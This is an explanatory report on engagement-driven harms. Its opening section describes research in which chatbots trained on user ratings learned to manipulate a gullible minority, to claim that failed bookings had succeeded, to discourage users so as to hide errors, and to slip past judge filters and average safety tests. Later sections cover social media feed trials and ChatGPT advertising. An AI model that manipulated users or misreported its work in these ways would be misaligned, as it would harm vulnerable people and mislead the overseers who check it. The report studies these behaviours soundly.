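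Many people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction would rather have an honest answer than approval. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations, in which as few as 2% of users were gameable. Each conversation came with notes like those a chatbot's memory feature might store, giving the user's age, job, history and character traits. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

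A calculation with invented numbers shows which policy earns the highest ratings. Suppose ordinary users rate an honest reply 8 and an encouraging one 2, while gameable users rate the honest reply 3 and the encouraging one 9.

| Policy | Rating from ordinary users (98%) | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
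| Encouraging only with gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

A chatbot that cannot tell users apart gets the best ratings by being honest, because encouraging everyone would lower its ratings drastically. If it can identify gameable users, it can get higher ratings by treating them differently from other users. The gain averages only 0.12 points across all conversations, but it is 6 points in each conversation with a gameable user.

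The ratings in the experiment follow the same pattern. The last column below applies these ratings to a population where 2% of users are gameable.

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average at 2% gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

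The chatbot trained on the mixed population became more popular with both ordinary and gameable users, but behaved harmfully only with the gameable ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the notes described Mateo as open to feedback, the chatbot praised his courage and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as suggestible, with everything else unchanged, it told him that his staff and family were to blame and he should assert his dominance.

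The chatbot's change of tactics is unlikely to be accidental by the practical test of intent described earlier. When Williams and colleagues had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, yet the chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

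Chatbots may learn to exploit minorities smaller than 2%. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the team argues that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. For comparison, a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny fraction of its training text. If this is right, a chatbot with 100 million users could learn to exploit a much smaller minority than one with 10,000 users.

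### Why the remedies sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples taught the chatbot to behave well in general, but the ratings still rewarded it for making exceptions.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The team tried several versions, including one that gave the judge a long list of principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably, and it failed in two ways.

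In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies. The chatbot became harmful anyway, because it could learn from borderline replies that passed the filter. If a reply that declines to judge a smoker rates higher than one that urges them to quit, the chatbot learns that more approval earns higher ratings, and it can go on to give far worse replies than any it trained on. One chatbot trained with a filter told a lorry driver that smoking was a necessary tool for the job. By the end of therapy training, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation.

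The judge often failed to recognise harm in booking help and advice on risky actions. Filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then avoided admitting the error by discouraging users from booking. When a user asked about film festival tickets, it said that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. Users will eventually discover that a confirmation was false, but they may never suspect that the chatbot put them off the festival.

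In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. As long as the ratings reward manipulation, removing one form of it leaves room for a subtler one. An audience member asked whether a company could identify gameable users and leave their ratings out of training. Carroll thought the chatbot might already contain the information needed to do this, but had not worked out an answer.

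### How average safety scores hide the harm

Developers usually run standard tests on a chatbot before they release it. Williams and colleagues ran three of these tests. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. The first checks whether the chatbot changes its answers to quiz questions when the user voices an opinion, and the second checks whether it gives more favourable feedback on work that the user claims to like or to have written. The third test measures how often the chatbot completes a sentence with toxic language. Lower scores are better on all three.

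| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Two of the three tests detected some change in the chatbot that was harmful to everyone. The chatbot that targeted a minority scored no worse than the original model. The one trained with safety examples scored much better than the original, so a developer relying on these tests would have chosen it as the safest of the four, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

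Averages hide harm to a minority partly by diluting it. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to 90% of gameable users, and they make up 2% of the population, only 1.8% of users receive a harmful reply. That could still be 1.8 million people in a product with 100 million users. A large enough test would detect harm that was only diluted. The bigger problem is that the test questions came without notes about a gullible user, so they did not trigger the harmful behaviour, and more questions of the same kind would not have revealed it.

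Developers could instead run the tests with users' stored notes attached. When a reader asked below the blog post whether this would expose the harm, the team replied that such tests would be cheap enough to run periodically and would probably detect some harmful behaviours, but not all. The filter had the same limitation, as it missed the subtler nudges. The tests would also require users' notes, or realistic imitations of them, which outside evaluators seldom have.

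### Objections and replies

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was small even in 2024 and is far less capable than the chatbots people use in late 2026. Williams and colleagues report that harmful behaviour also emerged in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The behaviour is therefore not peculiar to one model, but Gemma 2 is also old and small by current standards. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. More capable models should also be better at inferring which users are gameable. But they may also have more robust safety training, and these experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

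A more serious objection is that the simulated users liked harmful replies because they were instructed to. In the overspending scenarios, for instance, the model playing a gameable user was told that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore tests whether training will produce a chatbot that finds and exploits such users if they exist, but provides no evidence about how many there are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and that there is good reason to expect one because people enjoy validation, rate a reply before its consequences appear, and cannot see everything a chatbot does.

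Williams and colleagues did not test real users because repeatedly releasing and retraining a chatbot would be expensive, and exposing people to harmful advice would be ethically doubtful. They cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. They consider this a conservative guide to the effects of training on user feedback, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator and so cannot tailor its tactics to them. However, Wen and colleagues' tasks involved facts and computer code, and people may be harder to mislead about their own addictions. OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic model in April 2025, covered later, provides evidence from a real product.

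The notes about users also made the chatbot's task easy, since they almost stated outright who was gameable. Williams and colleagues tried weaker cues in further experiments. In one, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" in the earlier notes had made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another, there were no notes and the users' opening messages differed only subtly. The chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message but did better after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on how users responded, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

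Half of the users in those experiments were gameable, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could target a small minority. With the invented ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating only when the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 50%. If half of all users are gameable, almost any cue can raise the chance above 50%. If only 2% are, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The planted notes were that informative, but a slightly wistful remark about cigarettes would not be. Targeting a small minority therefore depends on detailed information about each user. The team used the notes partly as a stand-in for what a chatbot could learn over very long conversations, and commercial chatbots with memory do collect such information.

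### Later work on where sycophancy comes from

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every stage of training in models whose developers had published the whole process. It appeared mainly while the models were learning to predict text and imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences. This fits the earlier point that models can pick up flattery from human writing. The paper also argues that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers to users, although developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement.

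The finding weakens any claim that a sycophantic chatbot must have been trained on ratings. It does not contradict Williams and colleagues, who began with a model that behaved well in most situations and showed that training on ratings could make it harmful. The finding also concerns general sycophancy, which affects everyone, whereas their therapy chatbot flattered only a few users.

Companies can also make chatbots less truthful without using ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the user stated a belief. A company that makes its chatbot warmer to please customers could therefore also make it more sycophantic.

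*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on where sycophancy comes from as mixed. An early study found it in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later attempt to reproduce this with OpenAI's models failed. The paper also summarises a 2025 test of 11 models, which protected users' self-image more than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of cases, the models endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The test also found that the preference data used in training rewarded such behaviour, which supports the assumption that people rate flattering replies more highly. However, users who approve of flattery may not approve of encouragement to take heroin, and Williams and colleagues had to assume what share of real users would.

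## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Randomised experiments can measure in real people some of what researchers had to assume in the models and simulations. Researchers randomly assign volunteers either to keep using a product as usual or to use a changed version. The two groups then differ on average only in which version they use, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the change if it is too large to be due to chance.

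*Social media detox and youth mental health*, a widely reported study of a week without social media, had no randomly assigned comparison group. Of its 373 young adults, 295 chose to take the break, and their depression scores fell by about 25% and their anxiety scores by 16%. People who choose a break probably expect to feel better, and some would have felt better that week anyway. Several psychologists said the design allowed for bias, according to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025). The larger randomised trials have found much smaller effects.

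Most trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how far people's scores typically lie from the average. Using SDs makes it possible to compare results from questionnaires with different scales. In one trial described below, depression scores ran from 0 to 24 and had an SD of about 5.7 points, so an improvement of 0.1 SD is a little over half a point. That would move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 54% of it.

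### Changing what the feed shows

The first famous experiment on a feed is remembered mainly for its ethics. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. A study this large can detect differences too small for anyone to notice. People may also match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different. Facebook treated users' acceptance of its data policy as consent, but the journal later published an expression of concern about whether users had given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

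Many researchers now recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that can record or rearrange a feed without the platform's permission. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used one to compare Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated tweets from both lists in random order.

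| | Engagement ranking | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Political tweets hostile to the other side | 46% | 38% |

Tweets from the engagement ranking left readers angrier (by 0.27 SD), but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). They made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). Readers were only marginally more likely to say they wanted to see such tweets (0.06 SD), and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (0.18 SD). At least for politics, this is direct evidence of the gap between engagement and considered judgement assumed in the models.

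Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, reordering the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated so that the ones the user said they wanted came first. These lists contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because they left out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on opponents did not. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by putting the less hostile one first, the list satisfied users just as well and was much less divisive. However, nobody has used either ranking as a feed over time, because the study only reordered a handful of tweets that people had already read. A later version of the paper aptly calls the study an audit of the algorithm, since it recorded immediate reactions to single tweets.

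Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested changes to the feeds of 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) over ten days in the summer of 2024. The feeds were unaltered for the first three days. A language model then began scoring political posts for signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. For one group, a browser extension moved such posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added more of them. The study was published in *Science* in 2025.

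People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party about 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. In short surveys in the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on 100-point scales, and the second group reported similar increases. Ranking therefore changed how people felt while they scrolled, but these emotional differences had faded by the survey after the experiment.

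Demoting the hostile posts had no measurable effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If these findings hold generally, a platform could remove much of the hostility without losing much revenue. However, the trial could have been too small to detect a slight drop in engagement.

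In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's ranking as a whole. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, according to Nature Asia's summary. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative views on current issues. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. Users who switched to the chronological feed hardly changed.

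The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains the asymmetry. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This weakens a common reading of some earlier experiments as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect polarisation. During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no effect on polarisation. These people had used the algorithmic feed for years, so the experiment could not show what that feed had already done to them.

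*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of alternative rankings by outside researchers. The six-month test took place around the 2024 election and covered 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Five groups each received a different ranking. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, another did this and demoted insults and outrage, and the others added news or posts likely to appeal across party lines. Taken together, the new rankings reduced a measure of partisan dislike by 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

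These results cast doubt on the idea that a kinder feed makes people happier, and another trial casts more. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), an extension hid rude and abusive posts on the same three platforms. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression among 664 participants were 0.15 SD worse in the filtered group than in the control group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts does not by itself explain the result.

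Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from others. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and fewer from celebrities or institutions. People can still learn what their acquaintances care about from an ugly argument among them. The explanation is plausible, but the result needs repeating. Stray and colleagues used much of the same software with far more people, and their rankings did not worsen well-being, although those rankings mostly moved or replaced posts rather than simply hiding them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also measured only the effect on readers, and they stress that moderation protects the people abusive posts target.

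### Removing access

Other researchers have paid people to stop using a platform. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* describes a study published in 2020, for which Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 people through Facebook advertisements before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated their accounts for four weeks spent more time seeing friends and family and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and were less polarised. Many still used Facebook less after the payments ended.

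*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger study, run during the 2020 presidential campaign. Meta invited users to take part and deactivated their accounts. The treatment group received $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the control group received $25 to stay away for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, which made it less likely that one group would report feeling better just because it expected to. The study measured emotional state with an index of how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. The journal version of November 2026 gives the same estimates as the original working paper.

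| Platform and year | Participants | Length of deactivation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 2,743 recruited | 4 weeks | 0.09 SD in well-being |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 0.060 SD in emotional state |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 0.041 SD in emotional state |

The 2020 Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold after correcting for the many other outcomes the project tested. Allcott and colleagues cite a review in which psychological interventions improved emotional state by 0.27 SD on average, and leaving Facebook improved it by a little over a fifth as much.

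Tracking data from participants' phones show that people spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook on other apps, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram. The Instagram figure therefore compares Instagram with other phone use and does not measure the benefit of putting the phone down. As in Anwar and colleagues' model, the result depends on what replaces the platform.

Meta employees were among the authors, and the company ran the deactivations. The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Meta's own unpublished deactivation study is discussed later, with the other company records.

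Smaller trials tend to report larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials of cutting down or quitting, with 1,491 participants. Depressive symptoms fell by 0.25 SD (plausible range 0.10 to 0.41), about four times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. Part of the difference may be real, since the trials studied different people and platforms and measured only depression. But participants know whether they have cut down, and many have read that this should help. May and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, but no correction can remove the effect of participants' expectations. The large 2020 study is the better guide to the average effect of leaving one platform for a few weeks.

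### Time limits and single features

Most people who worry about their social media use want to cut down rather than quit. A 2018 trial by Melissa Hunt and colleagues suggested that a daily cap might help. Students who limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day for three weeks became less lonely, and those who started with high depression scores became less depressed.

Four newer experiments at Carleton University in Canada, with more than 870 young adults, found no improvement in mental health. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, describes three of them in detail. Participants averaged nearly three hours of social media a day, and the researchers asked some of them to limit their three main apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. Weekly phone screenshots showed that most did not manage it, and they cut their use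 by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day. The experiments therefore show that telling people to cut down does little. They do not show how participants would have felt if they had kept to the limit. Students in Hunt's trial had started from about an hour a day, so they had much less to cut.

Few researchers have isolated the features that critics call addictive. In an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that turning off autoplay shortened viewing sessions and reduced daily viewing. This supports the earlier account of stopping cues, although the sample was small and Netflix is not a social feed. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) changed how 237 people received phone notifications for two weeks. People who got them in three daily batches felt more attentive and were in a better mood than those who got them as usual. People who got none benefited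 little and became more anxious about what they were missing. A rule that switched notifications off might therefore do less good than one that grouped them.

*Social Media Warnings Outdo Platforms' Own Screen-Time Nudges* (ScholarPeer, 2026) describes a Stanford trial in which American teenagers and young adults rated health warnings as more discouraging than the platforms' own reminders about screen time. The trial measured how persuasive participants found the messages but did not measure whether they logged off.

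### Measuring unwanted use

In an experiment first published in 2022 as "Digital Addiction", Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much of people's use is unwanted. They return to it in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026). They treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using a product today makes a person use it more later, and a self-control problem, in which a person plans to use it less and then fails to.

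In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones to record time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Each treatment was a test for one part of the definition:

- To test for habit, they paid one group $2.50 for every hour by which it reduced its use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.
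- To test for self-control problems, they let another group set daily limits for each app, which many participants could not override at once. Nobody had to use the limits, but 89% did, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks.

The demand for tools that lock people out of their own apps is good evidence that many people do not trust themselves to stop, because someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for one.

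Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used these results in an economic model to estimate that people would spend 31% less time on social media, a reduction of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. That is about twice the reduction the limits achieved, so the figure depends on the model as well as on observed behaviour. The effect also varied widely between participants, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

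If q is 0.5, as in the earlier example, 31% unwanted use implies that moreishness, the quantity p in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, is roughly 0.47. The user in that example would lose nearly half of the benefit the feed could have provided, but would still be better off than without it. The match is loose, because one model describes a single session and the other habits that build up over weeks. Yet Allcott, Gentzkow and Song reach a similar conclusion about real users. They put the cost of unwanted use at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform provides between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. They also found that participants consistently underestimated their future use of the apps, a mistake that users in the two-selves model don't make.

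Paying people to use the apps less improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 SD, mainly because they could concentrate better. The limits improved it by 0.04 SD, which could have been due to chance. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

Short videos have spread across most platforms since 2020, so the study is out of date in one important respect. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and they expect a tool buried in a phone's settings to achieve less. On the other hand, reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate of unwanted use.

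A person may also use a platform reluctantly because everyone else is there. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and backed the answers with real payments. In the 2023 version of the study, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram while their peers stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. These results suggest that many users would prefer the platforms not to exist, even though the amounts they wanted for leaving alone make the platforms look beneficial to them.

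A student who quits while others stay still misses out, which is a different problem from addiction and one that a time limit would not solve. The two problems may reinforce each other because, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out, one person's overuse makes the platform harder for friends to avoid. Bursztyn and colleagues measured what students would pay, not how they felt after leaving, and people may misjudge either one.

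### Trials with teenagers

Most of the public debate is about children, but nearly all of these experiments recruited adults. Teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of doing so. They may also depend more on social media for contact with friends. Results from adults could therefore overstate or understate the effects on teenagers.

Two British trials are designed to treat groups of pupils together, which should reduce the disadvantage of being the only one offline. ISRCTN's trial registry entry *NOMO app and teenage social media use* describes a study that assigned whole schools in England and Wales to receive an app or to wait for it. The app rewards pupils for reducing their use together, and the three-month programme ended in February 2026. The second trial, described in ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, will reduce social media use among pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford and measure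 anxiety as its main outcome. It will test time limits and curfews rather than a complete ban, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

The British government also commissioned a pilot with 13- to 17-year-olds, reported in Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026). For a month, 309 households tried a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, an overnight curfew or the removal of selected apps. Participants in all three groups reported better sleep and concentration, according to ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*. The research was qualitative, so it is more useful for learning how families cope with them than for estimating the restrictions' effect.

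### From average effects to harm

Even the best of these trials only measure what happens when willing adults change their own use for a few weeks while everyone else carries on as usual. They would not detect depression that develops over years. Willing adults may also be unusual. The 2020 deactivation study included only people who would deactivate their accounts for $25 a week, which probably excluded many of the heaviest and most attached users. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* that most existing research comes from the United States and Western Europe, and they plan a two-week trial in 23 countries.

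A harder problem is that these experiments change the feeds of individual users while the rest of the network stays the same. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person, but are poorly suited to changes in a whole society. If a platform adopted a new ranking for everyone, creators would write different posts and friends would respond to one another differently. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more under those conditions. The same reasoning applies to mental health, but a trial that treats isolated individuals cannot establish how large the difference would be or whether it would be an improvement.

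Very different patterns can produce the same average, as with the chatbots' safety scores. Each row below would produce the same result as the 2020 Facebook deactivation experiment.

| Effect of leaving the platform | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Everyone improves by 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 6% improve by 1 SD, and nobody else changes | 0.06 SD |
| 10% improve by 1 SD, and the rest get worse by about 0.04 SD | 0.06 SD |

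The platform slightly lowers everyone's mood in the first case and seriously harms about one user in 17 in the second. A trial cannot observe the same person both with and without the platform over the same weeks, so it cannot directly identify the users who are seriously harmed. The harm to them would make scores more spread out in one group than in the other, but the difference is only about 3% in this example, which most trials are too small to detect.

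The table shows only what is possible. A small average could equally come from a small effect on everyone, so anyone who claims that a minority is badly harmed needs evidence about that minority. Researchers can look for it by comparing subgroups, but with enough comparisons, some subgroups will differ by chance. In the 2020 study, the Instagram effect was concentrated among women aged 18 to 24. This fits common fears about the platform, but Allcott and colleagues had not planned the comparison. The Facebook effect was concentrated among people over 35, which few people had predicted. A convincing test would name the vulnerable group beforehand and recruit enough of its members. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an ordinary trial of 1,000 people would include only about 20 of them, or ten in each arm.

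## Advertising in search and chatbots: how it works and what experiments found

Experiments on advertising in search engines and chatbots have mostly measured which option people choose and whether they notice that someone paid to influence the choice, whereas the trials on feeds mostly measured how people felt and how long they stayed.

When someone asks a chatbot to recommend running shoes, the company that runs it could advertise in three ways. It could show a labelled advertisement below the answer without changing the answer. It could list a sponsor's shoes first while describing every pair neutrally. Or it could have the chatbot argue for the sponsor's shoes in the answer itself. ChatGPT shows labelled advertisements below its answers, and search engines have long sold places at the top of the page. The most alarming experimental results come from chatbots that argue for a sponsor's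 products.

### What older search experiments found

Search engines label their advertisements, but many users have missed the labels. In an experiment published in 2012, Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist showed a random group of users the label "paid advertisement". Those users clicked on 25% fewer advertisements than people who saw "sponsored links", and 27% fewer than people who saw "ads". The effect was strongest among people with little education or online experience. The wording alone caused the difference, so some of the usual clicks probably came from people who had not realised they were clicking on advertisements.

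In a study reported in 2017, Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues asked 1,000 people, chosen to represent German internet users, to mark the advertisements and the unpaid results on screenshots of Google pages. Only 1.3% got everything right, though a single missed area counted as a failure. In a related test, people who could not tell the two apart chose advertisements about twice as often as people who could, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

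The order of search results also influences people's choices. In a 2007 study, Bing Pan and colleagues secretly rearranged Google's results while tracking students' eye movements. The students favoured links near the top even when these were less relevant. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Search rankings biased towards one candidate shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, often without the voters noticing the bias. However, the voters learned about the candidates mainly from one session on a mock search engine, whereas a real campaign offers many other sources.

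A 2018 study by Raluca Ursu suggests a limit to this influence. It used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. A high position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but among the hotels they had clicked on, position did not affect which one they booked. Order may therefore affect which hotels people look at more than how they judge them.

All these studies predate AI-written answers, and search pages have changed a lot since then. Emails discussed later show that Google staff also worried about advertising's influence on search quality.

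### How ChatGPT selects advertisements

In January 2026, before it showed any advertisements, OpenAI set out its principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that advertisements would not influence answers and would always be separate and labelled, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

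OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults using the free version or Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month. Users can avoid the advertisements by paying for a higher tier or, on the free version, by accepting fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the company chooses an advertisement:

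1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find advertisements that might match.
2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates. It infers what the user wants from several turns and not only from the latest message, as Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.
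3. Filters check each candidate's relevance and eligibility, apply the advertiser's budget and targeting, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction decides the placement and the price.
5. A final check can suppress an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise it appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", and recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. The page doesn't give a formula, but in a common version of such auctions, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. Suppose a user is planning a dinner party. A meal-kit company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, which gives 2.0, and a grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, which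 gives 2.4. The grocer wins and pays $2.50 for a click, because $2.50 × 0.8 equals the meal-kit company's 2.0. Weighting by relevance keeps a rich advertiser from winning every auction simply by bidding more, but a highly relevant advertisement can still be for a poor product.

The models and code that choose advertisements are separate from those that write answers. This supports OpenAI's promise, since the answering model can write a reply without any information about the advertisement that will appear below it. Advertising could still influence answers more subtly if the company considers advertising revenue when deciding how to train the answering model.

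The system may also use past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements, depending on the country and the user's settings. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots needed detailed notes of this kind to single out vulnerable users. OpenAI says ChatGPT's advertising system uses the information only to pick an advertisement and cannot change what the chatbot says.

During the test, OpenAI excluded accounts that it knew or predicted to belong to people under 18, and kept advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By October it described checks that help keep advertisements out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These safeguards concern the conversation and do not exclude every product that might affect a vulnerable person. WeightWatchers, which sells weight-loss programmes, was among the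 advertisers whose results OpenAI publicised that month. If the system failed to recognise the risk, a user with an eating disorder might see such an advertisement while asking for a recipe, for example.

In May, OpenAI let companies buy ChatGPT advertisements directly and pay by the click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*). In August, it announced an expansion to 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). By 21 October, ChatGPT advertising was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

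ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annualised rate of $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the rate was $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised rate scales up recent sales to a full year, so a shopping peak can inflate it. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives revenue targets of $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Because the annualised rate reached $1 billion only at the end of August, actual revenue for 2026 will almost certainly miss the first target. The second target is more than thirty times the $3 billion rate.

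### An experiment with e-book buyers

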